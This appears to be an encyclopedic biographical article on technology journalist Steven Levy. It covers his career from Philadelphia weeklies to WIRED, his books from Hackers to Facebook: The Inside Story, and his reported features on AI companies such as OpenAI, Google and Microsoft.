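# Steven Levy: from Hackers to covering AI at WIRED

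## Career: from Philadelphia weeklies to WIRED

Steven Levy (born 1951) is an American technology journalist and editor at large of WIRED, a title for a senior writer who chooses his own subjects and usually runs no department. He began covering computers more or less by accident in the early 1980s, when he was about thirty and had spent several years writing about rock music and sport. The personal computer industry then consisted of small companies. He has since written eight books, from *Hackers* (1984) to *Facebook: The Inside Story* (2020), and by his own count over a thousand features and columns. In recent years much of his reporting has been about artificial intelligence and the companies that build it, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

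### Philadelphia and New Jersey

Levy earned a bachelor's degree in English at Temple University in Philadelphia, his home city, and a master's degree in literature at Pennsylvania State University. The fullest account of what came next is Riptide's *Steven Levy*, an interview he gave in the mid-2010s for the Shorenstein Center's oral history of journalism and digital technology. At Penn State he quickly realised that he would not be a scholar. He interned at the local newspaper, then went home to try being a writer. An alternative paper paid him $10 a story, and a few months later he was writing for *Philadelphia* magazine and the Sunday magazine of the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. He liked the freedom to tell true stories as narratives there. This was the period of the New Journalism, when reporters used scenes and voices as novelists did.

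Levy wanted to be a rock critic. His *Inquirer* pieces from 1976 and 1977 have titles like "Honky-tonk Odyssey" and "South Jersey's Oasis of Soul", and he also wrote about sports. He helped start the *Free Times*, which listed Philadelphia events each week, in 1976 and shared the job of editing it. He then took what he calls his first job, at *New Jersey Monthly*, a new magazine where he became senior editor.

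An editor there asked him to find Albert Einstein's brain. *The Search for Einstein's Brain* (Levy, 1978) describes the search. Thomas Harvey, the pathologist at Princeton Hospital, had removed the brain in 1955 and begun studying it, but no results had appeared. Levy's editor had a year-old letter from Einstein's executor that named Harvey but gave no address, and the hospital had no records. A colleague's friend in California referred Levy to a medical teacher who owned slides of Einstein's thalamus. The teacher referred him to a specialist in Chicago, who had examined the tissue, found nothing unusual and lost touch with Harvey. Levy then called the American Medical Association, where someone bent a rule and gave him an address in Wichita, Kansas. Harvey said at first that he had agreed not to talk, but Levy argued that the executor's letter amounted to permission, and got his interview.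 Harvey still had the brain. According to Neuroscience For Kids' *What Became of Albert Einstein's Brain?*, it was in two mason jars.

The article's claim that Einstein had asked for his brain to go to research, which Levy apparently took from the standard Einstein biography, is open to doubt. The National Museum of Health and Medicine, a US government museum, says that neither Einstein nor his family had given permission for the removal, and that the family accepted the study only when they learned of it. The museum also credits Levy's article with reviving interest in the affair.

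The story has nothing to do with computers, but Levy used some of the same methods in his later work. He read three popular books on relativity for it and reported that he now "at least misunderstood it clearly". He also had to persuade a reluctant man to see him before he had a story.

### The *Rolling Stone* assignment

Levy moved to New York in 1980 and began writing for national magazines. He had never touched a computer when he got his first story about them through Jane Fonda's film company. A former editor of Teresa Carpenter, the journalist who became Levy's wife, was working there. The company would think up ideas for magazine articles and option the film rights in advance to avoid a bidding war. One of its ideas was an article about computer hackers, which Levy could write if he found a magazine to run it. *Rolling Stone*, which he had already been writing for, took the piece, and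 the arrangement earned him a little extra.

Levy says the offer came "maybe" at the end of 1981. His website dates the published article to 1982, which is consistent with that timing.

Levy told Riptide that the word "hacker" had no criminal sense at the time and that people used it for oddballs and addicts. In California he instead found explorers who were building things, and he felt an immediate connection to the 1960s and the anti-war protests of his student days. By "hacker" Levy means a programmer who explores computers for pleasure, not someone who breaks into them. He also wanted a new subject, because rock was no longer the way into the world that it had been in 1968. Technology looked like a better one, since he could write about almost anything through it.

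Trade magazines, with money from the new personal computer industry, were replacing their hobbyist contributors with professionals. General magazines wanted computer stories from writers they already knew who could meet their standards. Levy worked for both. From April 1983 until the magazine closed in December 1985, he wrote a monthly column for *Popular Computing*, titled first "Telecomputing", then "Micro Journal", then "Computer Journal". He was also an editor for the *Whole Earth Software Catalog*, a guide Stewart Brand first published in 1984, and a regular columnist for *Rolling Stone*, according to his biography at Edge, a website for essays by scientists and writers.

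In his introduction to the 2007 volume of *The Best of Technology Writing*, Levy recalls finding a notebook labelled "1984 Northwest" from a reporting trip to Seattle in his *Popular Computing* days. He probably first visited Microsoft on that trip. He told the *Columbia Journalism Review* in 2025 that he had called to say he was coming, talked to Steve Ballmer, and then sat down in Bill Gates's office with no publicist in the room. His first interview with Steve Jobs was over dinner. For *Rolling Stone*, he spent time with the team finishing the Macintosh, and he says his was the first story about the machine.

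Levy met several of the industry's leaders before they had much protection from reporters, and he kept some of those relationships for decades. This is a large part of why companies later gave him access. His access is therefore hard to separate from his seniority, and a younger reporter could not easily get the same access.

*Hackers*, which grew out of the *Rolling Stone* article, appeared in 1984. Levy's second book, published in 1988, was about a murder. He told Riptide that he may have been hedging because he was unsure whether he wanted to be known only for technology. By the time he published *Artificial Life* (1992) and *Insanely Great* (1994), he had evidently decided to focus on technology.

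In the same years, Levy wrote for the Macintosh magazine *Macworld*. In December 1986 he started its Game Hall of Fame, an annual feature that ran until 2009. He also had a column there before he joined *Newsweek*, and readers kept telling him that they bought the magazine for it. An issue cost about five dollars. Levy worked out that he would earn more per column by selling it directly to readers for 25 cents, but he never tried it because finding an audience on his own seemed too hard.

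### *Newsweek*, 1995 to 2008

Levy joined *Newsweek* in 1995 as a senior editor and technology writer, and later became its chief technology writer. He told Riptide that he took the job after a long time freelancing, and that between the salary and the books he has "not been needy". He published *Crypto* (2001) and *The Perfect Thing* (2006) during this period. By 2007 he had a *Newsweek* column called "The Technologist".

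His best-known *Newsweek* article is "iPod Nation", the cover story of July 2004. It came with an interview with Steve Jobs and showed readers the fourth-generation iPod before Apple announced it. MacDailyNews' *Newsweek* (2004), a notice on an Apple news site, recommended the article as a history of the player and quoted Jobs on seeing white headphones on every block of Madison Avenue. Jobs was in the article, so the early look presumably came from Apple itself, although people sometimes describe it as a scoop against a secretive company. Apple got the cover of a national news magazine, and Levy told CJR that everyone wanted to be on the cover when he worked at *Newsweek*.

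In 2007 Apple gave advance iPhones to four journalists for review: Levy, Ed Baig, Walt Mossberg and David Pogue. Levy had already played with the phone a few times by that April, when he discussed it in the interview *Steven Levy* (Carugati, 2007) before it went on sale. He called some of its ideas "magical" but withheld judgement on how it would perform on a real phone network. He also said that these previews could be awkward, because Jobs would show him something unreleased and keep asking whether it wasn't amazing. Levy said it often was, but that a journalist does not want to commit himself on the spot, and that Jobs's enthusiasm was hard to resist.

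In the early 1990s, Levy consulted for newspaper companies and told executives that 100 million people would be on the internet. He found them curious but not alarmed. At *Newsweek*, he had less influence than his position might suggest. In the middle of the decade, the magazine had to choose between building a website and developing for Blackbird, an online publishing system from Microsoft. Levy complained, but the magazine chose Blackbird and had to abandon it a couple of years later. He proposed, to anyone who would listen, giving all of *Newsweek*'s content to five people in Silicon Valley and letting them invent something.

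He was still discussing the subject in October 2007, in an interview with *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The blog post *Stephen Levy & Technology* (2007) quotes his argument that all publishing has to become electronic in the long run. He expected a device that could match nearly everything good about a printed book, but did not know whether it would take five years or thirty. He broke the news of Amazon's Kindle that year.

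Levy left *Newsweek* for WIRED in 2008. When he discusses *Newsweek*'s end in the Riptide interview, he talks more about the institution and the colleagues who took buyouts or had to go than about why he left. He had not expected the magazine to vanish, and he felt lucky that publishers were still hiring in his field.

### WIRED, Medium and back

Levy had been writing for WIRED for about fifteen years when he joined its staff as a senior writer in 2008. In *One Fateful Phone Call*, Battelle (2025) recalls Louis Rossetto, one of the founders, recruiting staff in September 1992 for a magazine that would launch early the next year and be "the bible of the digital revolution". Levy contributed from the start. He told Digiday in *Tech journo Steven Levy on his move to Medium* that he wrote the second cover story before the first issue had gone to press. He published *In the Plex*, his book on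 Google, in 2011 while he was on staff. His one complaint about those years was that WIRED kept asking him to bring his sources to its conferences. He felt that he could ask such people for only so many favors, and he preferred to ask for help with stories.

He gave up the job in 2014. Evan Williams, a co-founder of Twitter, had started Medium, a site where anyone could publish an article, and was now hiring professional journalists to run publications on it. In June, *Levy named editor of new tech site* (Roush, 2014) relayed the news from the *New York Times* that Levy would be editor in chief of a still unnamed technology publication. He would write for it and commission articles from others.

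Levy gave several reasons for moving to Medium. He told the *Times* that he could keep doing what he did best while working with a start-up from a founder he admired. He told Digiday that he could build a site that reflected his own sensibility and write shorter pieces than WIRED had room for. He also liked that Medium was not secure or established. Journalism had to find someone to pay for it, and he could take part in the search while Medium paid for his work.

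The site launched as Backchannel on 7 October 2014. Malik (2014), a technology writer and investor, welcomed it that day and thought Levy was the perfect choice to lead it because of his eye for subjects that outlast the news cycle. He also complained that Levy at times "glosses over the tough & important questions" in his engrossing narratives. Malik makes the criticism briefly and without examples, but it is fair to keep in mind because Levy depends on companies giving him access.

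Levy ran Backchannel with Sandra Upson as executive editor. The site was to earn money from sponsorship and labelled advertising, but Medium did not need it to make much. Levy told Riptide that its purpose was to draw readers and writers to Medium as a whole. Medium measured reading time, and he said the staff did not chase traffic.

That arrangement left Backchannel dependent on Medium's strategy, which changed. In March 2016, Fortune (2016) reported, citing sources close to the company, that Medium was putting less emphasis on its own publications. In June, Condé Nast, the owner of WIRED, announced that it was buying Backchannel and would place it beside WIRED and the technology site *Ars Technica* in a new Wired Media Group. Levy and Upson moved with it, and the journalist Jessi Hempel joined them from WIRED. Backchannel kept publishing on Medium, but as a client, Levy wrote in a note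 featured by Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2016). He asked for a moment of silence for the "platisher", a trade term for a company that is both platform and publisher.

In September 2017, Backchannel announced that it was leaving Medium, whose business model kept shifting, to become a weekly magazine on WIRED's website. Rosenberg, who had edited at Backchannel from July to Thanksgiving, described a "magazine-within-a-magazine" in *Where did 2017 go?* (2017). Backchannel stopped posting on Medium in January 2018. Levy was therefore away from WIRED for two years and worked at a sister publication for another year, although short biographies tend to imply that he has been at WIRED without a break since 2008.

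Levy has won a Clarion Award and several Computer Press Association Awards, including one for a 1998 report he co-wrote on the Year 2000 problem. He has also been a finalist for the National Magazine Award and for the Loeb Award in business journalism. In 2008 SVForum, a Silicon Valley organisation, named him one of its Visionaries, an honour it had earlier given to Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak.

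Levy's website lists his current title as editor at large. Backchannel, once a separate publication with its own staff, is now the name of his newsletter and column at WIRED. The name was still in use in late September 2026, when the news digest Newsroom America summarised a Backchannel piece about a 2015 retreat at which the computer pioneer Alan Kay and the investor Peter Thiel failed to connect.

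## The books, 1984 to 2020

Levy based his seven books about technology mainly on interviews, often with people recalling what they had done years before. For the last two, on Google and Facebook, the companies also gave him long access to their leaders and staff. The books are strong on what engineers believed they were doing, but weaker on people Levy did not interview or did not think important.

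### *Hackers*

In *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (Levy, 1984), Levy looks for the people who turned the computer from an institution's machine into something a person could play with, and asks why they did it. At first he saw hackers only as an interesting subculture, but his editor told him to be ambitious, and he ended up arguing that they were the main actors in a change that would affect everybody.

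The notes and afterwords in the 2010 edition of *Hackers* describe how Levy worked. He did more than a hundred interviews in 1982 and 1983, and also used newsletters, technical memos and club minutes. He rented a room in Palo Alto for part of the research. He wrote on an Apple II whose floppy disks held half a chapter each. Some of the publisher's salespeople wanted a different title because nobody knew what a hacker was.

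Levy's preface says that the book is "in no way a formal history". It follows three groups:

- programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s and 1960s
- hardware builders in northern California in the 1970s, many of whom met at the Homebrew Computer Club, where Steve Wozniak showed the Apple II
- young game programmers of the early 1980s, especially at Sierra On-Line, a company that Ken and Roberta Williams ran near Yosemite

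The MIT part starts in the winter of 1958–59 with Peter Samson, a freshman who joined the Tech Model Railroad Club. Samson cared less about the trains than about the telephone relays that controlled them from under the layout. MIT's big computer was an IBM 704. Users handed their programs to operators on punched cards and waited hours or days for a result. Samson and his friends found another machine, the TX-0, where they could sit at the console, watch a program fail and fix it on the spot. Levy traces most of what follows to that difference in access.

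By the mid-1960s the best of these programmers worked at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory under Marvin Minsky, who tolerated their pranks because they wrote the software the lab ran on. Richard Greenblatt wrote a version of LISP, the main programming language of AI research, for the lab's PDP-6 computer. Levy's first book therefore covered one of the birthplaces of AI, but he was more interested in the programmers than in whether machines could think. He does record a remark that sounds rather modern from Bill Gosper, another of the lab's stars, who marvelled that the researchers had attempted impossible tasks and blamed themselves for failing, when the trouble was that their computers were far too weak.

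### The hacker ethic

Levy's most influential idea is that these people shared a set of values, which he named the hacker ethic. He lists its principles:

- Access to computers, and to anything else that teaches how the world works, should be total.
- All information should be free.
- Mistrust authority and promote decentralization.
- Judge hackers by their hacking, and not by degrees, age, race or position.
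- A computer can be a means of creating art and beauty.
- Computers can change your life for the better.

One of Levy's examples illustrates most of the list. A decimal print routine is a small program that turns the computer's binary numbers into ordinary decimal ones. A poor programmer might need a hundred instructions for it. The MIT hackers borrowed from each other's versions and got it down to about fifty, but they got stuck there because everyone assumed the program had to subtract powers of ten stored in a table. A quiet hacker named Jenson found a 46-instruction method that needed no table. It produced the digits in reverse order but still printed them correctly. He announced it by pinning the code to a bulletin board.

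Levy says that nobody at MIT wrote these principles down at the time. The hackers silently agreed on them, and he inferred them from how people behaved and what they told him some twenty years later. The anthropologist Coleman (2012), in *Phreaks, Hackers, and Trolls*, credits Levy with first defining the hacker ethic and notes that academics, journalists and hackers now commonly use it to define hackers.

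The principle about judging people fairly holds up worst. Levy's list of irrelevant criteria leaves out sex, and the culture he describes was entirely male. He writes that there was never a "star-quality female hacker" and that "No one knows why". He adds that cultural bias against women cannot explain it, and reports Gosper's view that the cause was genetic. He offers no evidence for either claim. A few paragraphs earlier, he quotes a PDP-6 hacker who calls women "grossly unpredictable" and asks how a hacker could tolerate one, an attitude that seems to partly explain their absence.

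The next chapter has a better test case. Margaret Hamilton, whom Levy interviewed, was using the lab's PDP-1 computer for a weather simulation. One night Stewart Nelson and some friends wired a new instruction into it without permission. The machine worked when they tested it with their own assembler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. But Hamilton used the manufacturer's assembler, which was more sensitive to the small voltage drop caused by the new wiring, and her program stopped working the next day. She later took charge of the onboard computers for the Apollo moon flights, so her work put her among the best programmers in the book. Levy calls her an "Officially Sanctioned User" and tells the story mostly as a joke. In this case, only the men who were there at night had total access to the machine.

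Money is another difficulty, because the lab that mistrusted authority depended on government funds. When Greenblatt designed a computer specifically for LISP in the 1970s, ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for six at about $50,000 each. The hackers then split over how to sell the machine. Greenblatt wanted a small company run on hacker principles, while most of the others wanted investors and professional managers. The two resulting firms hired away much of the lab, and code that everyone had shared became a trade secret. Levy's last chapter follows Richard Stallman, who stayed behind and spent most of 1982 and 1983 writing his own equivalents of one firm's improvements so that its rival could have them. Stallman then left to write GNU, a free operating system.

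*PC Magazine*'s reviewer, Robin Raskin, objected in 1985 that a true hacker is just as content inside a corporation, and that Levy was naive about the collective spirit of computing. By 2010 Levy partly agreed with the first point. He wrote in his new afterword that he and the older hackers had worried that commerce would stifle innovation, but that hacking had thrived anyway. Greenblatt and Stallman, whom he revisited for the afterword, disagreed.

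### The Hackers Conference

Levy's *Hackers* prompted Stewart Brand of the *Whole Earth Catalog* to bring its subjects together. In November 1984, the week the book came out, about 150 programmers met at an abandoned Army camp north of San Francisco. Many people from different parts of the book had never met. They slept in bunk beds, washed the dishes and showed each other their programs. They also had copies of the book, and those who appeared in it used the index to find their passages and check them for errors. Those who had been left out sulked, and some were still complaining to Levy a decade later.

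At a session Levy hosted on the future of the hacker ethic, Brand said that information wants to be expensive, because it is so valuable, and also wants to be free, because the cost of distributing it keeps falling. He was describing a conflict between the two, but people usually quote only the second half, and "information wants to be free" became a slogan.

The conference became an annual event, but it did not restore the positive meaning of "hacker". In 1988 a CBS crew came to the fifth conference, supposedly to celebrate hackers, and broadcast a piece in which security specialists warned about them.

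*Hackers* had a slow start. The *New York Times* called it "a monstrously overblown magazine story", a line Levy quotes in the 2010 edition. Readers of *PC Magazine* later voted it the best science and technology book of the previous twenty years.

### *Artificial Life*

Levy's next book, *The Unicorn's Secret* (1988), is his only one not about technology. Its subject is Ira Einhorn, a well-known figure in the Philadelphia counterculture who fled before his trial for killing his girlfriend, Holly Maddux. NBC later adapted it into a two-part miniseries.

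He returned to computers with *Artificial Life* (Levy, 1992). Artificial life is the study of lifelike behaviour, such as reproduction and evolution, in programs and machines, though people often wrongly describe the book as being about AI. Levy starts with the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on self-reproducing automata in the 1940s, and goes on to simulated flocks of birds, computer viruses and insect-like robots. Lanham writes in *Clocks Running Backwards* that Levy drew on many interviews and the proceedings of the field's first workshops, which Christopher Langton organised from 1987.

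Levy explains Tierra, a program by the University of Delaware biologist Thomas Ray, in more detail than any other program. Ray wanted programs to evolve without a person choosing the winners. Langton and a colleague at Los Alamos advised him to run them on an imaginary computer simulated inside a real one, so they could not function if they escaped.

Each organism in Tierra is a short program that copies itself into another part of a shared block of memory, which Ray called the soup. The organisms take turns using the processor. Once the soup is 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them, usually the oldest first, though it deletes faulty ones sooner. Random changes to the memory and copying errors make some offspring differ from their parents.

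On 3 January 1990 Ray put in a single organism, 80 instructions long. Its descendants filled the soup, and then the following happened:

1. A mutant of 79 instructions appeared and overtook the original, because a shorter program takes less processor time to copy.
2. An organism of 45 instructions spread. Ray thought that a program needed something over 60 to copy itself. This one was a parasite: it found a complete organism and used that organism's copying code. When parasites became too common they crowded out their hosts, and then their own numbers fell.
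3. Some hosts stopped posting their location in memory. A parasite that relied on this information lost track of its own size and position and could not copy itself again. The change made the hosts longer and slower, but they nearly wiped out the parasites.
4. New parasites appeared with extra code for measuring themselves, and these could use the resistant hosts.

The first rounds of this took about ten minutes. In longer runs, Ray found "hyper-parasites", hosts that detected a parasite and took over its processor time. By about 550 million instructions, these hosts had eliminated the parasites. The survivors evolved into groups whose members could reproduce only with each other's help. Then a program of just 27 instructions got between two of them and intercepted the copying code as it passed.

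Levy says that Tierra produced its arms race "without any manipulation whatsoever", which is a slight overstatement. Short programs won because Ray had set the system to favour them, and he could have made it favour long ones. But he had not written parasitism or resistance into the first organism, and both reappeared in run after run. Diversity still appeared when he switched off the background mutations and the copying errors, apparently because parasites damaged their hosts' code while using it.

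Whether any of this was alive depends on the definition of life. Ray's definition requires self-replication and open-ended evolution. Tierra clearly had the first, but a finite run cannot establish that evolution would keep producing new things forever. Ray said that more complex organisms would need computers several orders of magnitude more powerful. He also admitted that "What we see is what we know." An ecologist looking at Tierra will notice the parasites and may miss whatever has no counterpart in nature. In *Virtual 'Life' Evolves in the Lab*, Garfinkel (1992) took a bolder message from the book, that it may no longer be fruitful to distinguish such simulations from reality.

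Lanham thought that artificial life was in a sense the opposite of AI. As he understood it in the early 1990s, AI imposed an expert's way of thinking on a problem from above. Artificial life started with simple rules and let complicated behaviour emerge, as in an ant colony where no ant has a plan. The contrast is less sharp now because today's AI models learn from data instead of following rules written by experts. But the aims still differ, and nobody built Tierra to answer questions or solve a user's problem.

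Some people and ideas did move between the fields, however. In the late 1970s, a hacker at MIT's AI lab was explaining the game of Go to Ray and told him that programs could reproduce, which Ray had not heard before. Levy says that world-class engineers have told him they went into AI after reading *Artificial Life*. That is plausible, but the evidence is his own report.

The Kirkus reviewer thought Levy's *Artificial Life* might be the most comprehensive account of the subject so far. Much later, in *The Code is Alive*, Moynihan and Loewith found its chapter on Tierra "strikingly prescient".

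### Apple and encryption

Levy wrote two books about Apple products. *Insanely Great* (1994) is a history of the Macintosh, whose designers Levy had met before its launch. *The Perfect Thing* (2006) is about the iPod and its effect on the music business, and includes interviews with Steve Jobs and Bill Gates, among others. Levy wrote its chapters to stand alone and shuffled their order, in imitation of the iPod's best-known feature. This makes it hard to build an argument from one chapter to the next. The writer Cory Doctorow thought no one had yet done a better job of assessing the changes the iPod brought.

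*Crypto* (2001) is about how strong encryption passed from governments to the public, a subject Levy had covered for WIRED in 1993 in "Crypto Rebels". Previously, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a key beforehand. In the 1970s Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed using a pair of keys instead. Anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key will open it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman then produced RSA, a practical version. It works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard.

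The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, did not want everyone to have strong encryption. In the 1990s the government promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Privacy activists who called themselves cypherpunks fought it, and the plan failed.

The subtitle of *Crypto* gives Levy's conclusion that the "code rebels" beat the government and saved privacy in the digital age. Their victory over the government is a reasonable summary of the 1990s, but the claim about privacy went too far. Encryption protects a message from eavesdroppers, but not the information that people hand over to the company running the service. That information became a large part of the story in Levy's next two company histories. *Crypto* won the grand prize for e-books at the 2001 Frankfurt Book Fair.

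### Google and Facebook

For *In the Plex* (2011), Levy spent two years observing Google from the inside. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute that published a podcast with him that July, says he had the full cooperation of Google's managers. He wanted to explain how the company worked and what its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were trying to build.

Part of his answer was AI. A 2011 Brain Pickings article, "In The Plex", quotes a passage in which Levy writes that Google's principle was to serve its users but that one of its goals was a "giant artificial intelligence learning machine", with uncertain consequences for everyone. This was more than ten years before ChatGPT, when most people still thought of Google as a search engine that sold advertising. Levy's time inside the company had shown him a goal that outsiders could easily miss. In the same passage he writes that Google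 professed moral purity and seemed to have a blind spot about its technology's effects on privacy and property rights.

Levy was not simply repeating Google's view, but the reviews suggest that his access made him sympathetic to the company. Brain Pickings found *In the Plex* sober but also noted its tenderness and Levy's clear affection. *The Great God Google* (2011) praised the book as a "brisk-but-detailed" history and drew from it a lesson flattering to Google, that almost nothing can stop a remarkable idea executed well at the right time. That review and The New Republic's *Don't Be Evil* both considered the book alongside Siva Vaidhyanathan's *The Googlization of Everything*, subtitled "And Why We Should Worry". The pairing was sensible, because Levy's book explains much more about how Google's engineers saw the world than about how the company looked from outside. Amazon named *In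 the Plex* its best business book of the year.

*Facebook: The Inside Story* (2020) draws on about three years of interviews. Levy already knew Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, and had visited him for the 2010 afterword to *Hackers*. Zuckerberg told him then that Facebook had a hacker culture, believed in moving fast and thought it was OK to break things. He also cited the idea that information wants to be free, which he had read was a core part of hacking. Facebook's information was mostly about its users, who numbered 400 million at the time.

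*Facebook: The Inside Story* is much darker than *In the Plex*. Levy traces Facebook's later troubles, including those that followed the 2016 US election, to its mission of connecting the whole world and its haste in pursuing it. The company's leaders kept talking to him as the scandals emerged, and in 2018 Zuckerberg invited him to his home. Levy's access at Google had mainly shown him how people at a successful company thought, but at Facebook he could also question the people responsible while they were under attack and record how they explained themselves.

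Levy told CJR in 2025 that, after publication, Facebook said he had done "a fair job" and that no one would ever get such access again. Facebook's opinion is not independent evidence that the book was fair, and a harsher critic might count it against him. The remarks suggest that the company regretted giving him access more than it resented him. Levy said that he and Zuckerberg exchanged some friendly texts afterwards, but that he had not interviewed Zuckerberg since.

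## Reported features on AI and the companies building it

Until about 2015 Levy wrote about AI occasionally, when there was an event such as a chess match, and otherwise covered subjects such as search engines, phones and encryption. He began covering AI regularly in 2015 and 2016, while he was running Backchannel, and it became his main subject after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the longer articles are access reporting, in which a company lets a journalist interview its leaders and watch it at work. Their reliability depends partly on what the companies were willing to show him.

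### From Deep Blue to the launch of OpenAI

In May 1997, world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a six-game match in New York to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Levy had written *Newsweek*'s cover story before the match, "The Brain's Last Stand". He also came up with the cover line, according to the Afflictor blog post *Today, Those Aspects Seem To Loom Larger Than The Technological Achievement*.

The cover line was very good, but it didn't describe the match very well. Deep Blue examined some 200 million chess positions a second and could do nothing else, so its victory was hardly a defeat for the brain in general. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the match, gives the *Newsweek* cover as an example of how the press turned the match into a contest between man and machine. IBM had a press room for 90 people but ended up accrediting more than 300, who took over half of the building's top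 floor. The company wanted the match to look momentous, and Levy's cover helped, whatever his reasons.

Levy's next large article on AI came more than thirteen years later, in December 2010, when he introduced a WIRED package on the subject with "The AI Revolution Is On". One of his examples was a Diapers.com warehouse where the goods seemed to be in no sensible order but robots could find them. He argued that AI had succeeded after researchers stopped trying to copy human reasoning and built systems for particular jobs, often with statistical methods. The article was a better guide to AI than the chess cover, and it came a few months before his book *In the Plex*, which described Google's ambition to build a learning machine.

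In December 2015, on the day OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit research laboratory, Backchannel published Levy's interview with Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the lab's co-chairs. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, also took part in the interview, which people still go back to. Altman and Musk said they wanted many people to have powerful AI, so that no single company or government could control it. Levy asked whether that would also help a Dr. Evil. Altman thought it far more likely that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor.

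*OpenAI*, in the electronics magazine Elektor, quotes Altman from the interview on "individual empowerment" and explains why a superintelligence that everyone could use might be safer than one with a single owner. The blogger Scott Alexander used the same interview to attack OpenAI's plan. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he imagines a world that tries to prevent a monopoly on atomic weapons by mailing every household instructions for building them. The weapons tend to explode if built incorrectly, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

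Alexander objected that Altman and Musk were worrying about who would use a superhuman AI when nobody yet knew how to control one. A careful laboratory with a lead over its rivals has time to work on safety. If it publishes everything, it gives up that lead, and the least careful developer sets the pace. Levy's question about Dr. Evil was about misuse, and he did not get Altman and Musk to say much about the separate problem of losing control of the system itself. But he did get them to explain their reasoning in enough detail for Alexander to criticize it.

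### Machine learning at Google and Apple

Levy published two long Backchannel articles in the summer of 2016 about machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. In the first, from June, he described how Google was retraining its engineers. In its "ninja" programme, people from other teams sat next to a mentor for six months and built something with machine learning. Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research group, guessed that a few thousand of Google's roughly 25,000 engineers were already proficient, and he wanted nearly all of them to be.

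The second article, from August, was about Apple, which people in the field thought was falling behind. Apple invited Levy to its headquarters, where senior executives and two of the scientists behind Siri, its voice assistant, spent most of a day with him. They gave him a two-page agenda of products that used machine learning. He learned that in July 2014 Apple had moved Siri's U.S. speech recognition to a neural network, a learning system built from many simple connected units. Apple had not announced the change. Its scientists told him errors had fallen by half or more.

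The date of the switch was news, and it usefully corrected the idea that Apple had no serious AI. The error figure is weaker because Apple gave a ratio without the underlying rates, so readers could not tell whether Siri had become good or was only less bad than before. Apple wanted to answer its critics, and it had chosen the subject, the people to interview and the numbers. Levy made the purpose of the meeting fairly obvious, which helps, but he could not test Siri's error rate himself.

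### OpenAI, the transformer and Microsoft

Levy returned to OpenAI in 2023 for "What OpenAI Really Wants", the cover story of WIRED's October issue. According to the newsletter Cncentrate, which interviewed him about the feature, he spent a lot of time with Altman, whom he had known for years, and with the company's staff in San Francisco.

Levy found that OpenAI was organised around the belief that it would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at any cognitive task. He asked several executives whether someone who did not expect AGI could work there comfortably, and most thought not. The company's financial documents also provided for the possibility that AI would upend the economic system in which its investors hoped to be paid. The documents are better evidence of the belief than the executives' answers. Executives may say they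 expect AGI because it sounds impressive, but that would be a stranger reason to plan for it in financial documents.

Levy could also compare OpenAI in 2023 with what Altman had told him in the 2015 interview, when he said its work would be open to everyone. By 2023 it had a for-profit arm and billions of dollars from Microsoft, and it was keeping the details of GPT-4, its best model, secret.

In November 2023, about two months after the feature came out, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within days. Levy's time with Altman and his staff had given him little chance to learn of such a quarrel, since executives who arrange a reporter's visits are unlikely to volunteer that their own board distrusts them.

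Levy's March 2024 feature was a history of the eight Google researchers who wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Most large language models (LLMs), the systems trained on vast amounts of text that run ChatGPT and its rivals, use this design. Earlier language programs typically read a sentence one word at a time and carried a summary forward, so they tended to lose track of words from much earlier. A transformer compares each word with the others in the passage to determine which ones matter for its meaning. It can make many of these comparisons at once, which suits the chips used to train AI models. The day after the feature appeared, Nieman Lab recommended it to journalists in *8 Google employees invented modern AI. Here’s the inside story* (Scire, 2024).

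Levy told the story through the people who did the work, much as he had with the MIT hackers. Jakob Uszkoreit had been arguing for replacing the older method with attention. Noam Shazeer, a celebrated Google programmer, joined after overhearing colleagues discuss the project in a corridor, and rewrote much of the code. The eight called themselves equal contributors and listed their names in random order, which makes it hard to say who deserves credit for what. Levy was relying on memories about seven years old, and nearly all of the eight had companies to promote by then. But with eight people he could check one account against another, and none of them still worked for Google.

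Google has continued to lose people who appear in Levy's articles. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported in August that Dean was leaving after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Three other well-known Google engineers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, joined him. The split was friendly, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor and will supply computing power. Shazeer, who had left Google and later returned, had already moved to OpenAI.

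Levy's other big feature of 2024 was about Microsoft under its chief executive, Satya Nadella. He told CJR that the subject interested him because people had thought Microsoft was in slow decline, living off Windows and Office, and then its investment in OpenAI helped make it, for a time, the most valuable company in the world. Microsoft knew him and invited him in. He presented his plan for the story and also asked for interviews about two matters the company would not have chosen. One was its treatment of Slack, a maker of workplace messaging software, which had led to a European Union investigation. The other was conduct that the US Federal Trade Commission was examining. The finished story was mainly about Microsoft's success but included the antitrust material.

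### AGI and agents

Levy wrote two articles in 2025 that needed less cooperation from the companies. One, published in July, was about a clause in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. If OpenAI's board declared that it had reached AGI, Microsoft could lose its rights to technology developed afterwards. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, so a lot of money depended on a term that researchers could not agree how to define. The two companies revised the contract that October to require an independent panel to verify any such declaration.

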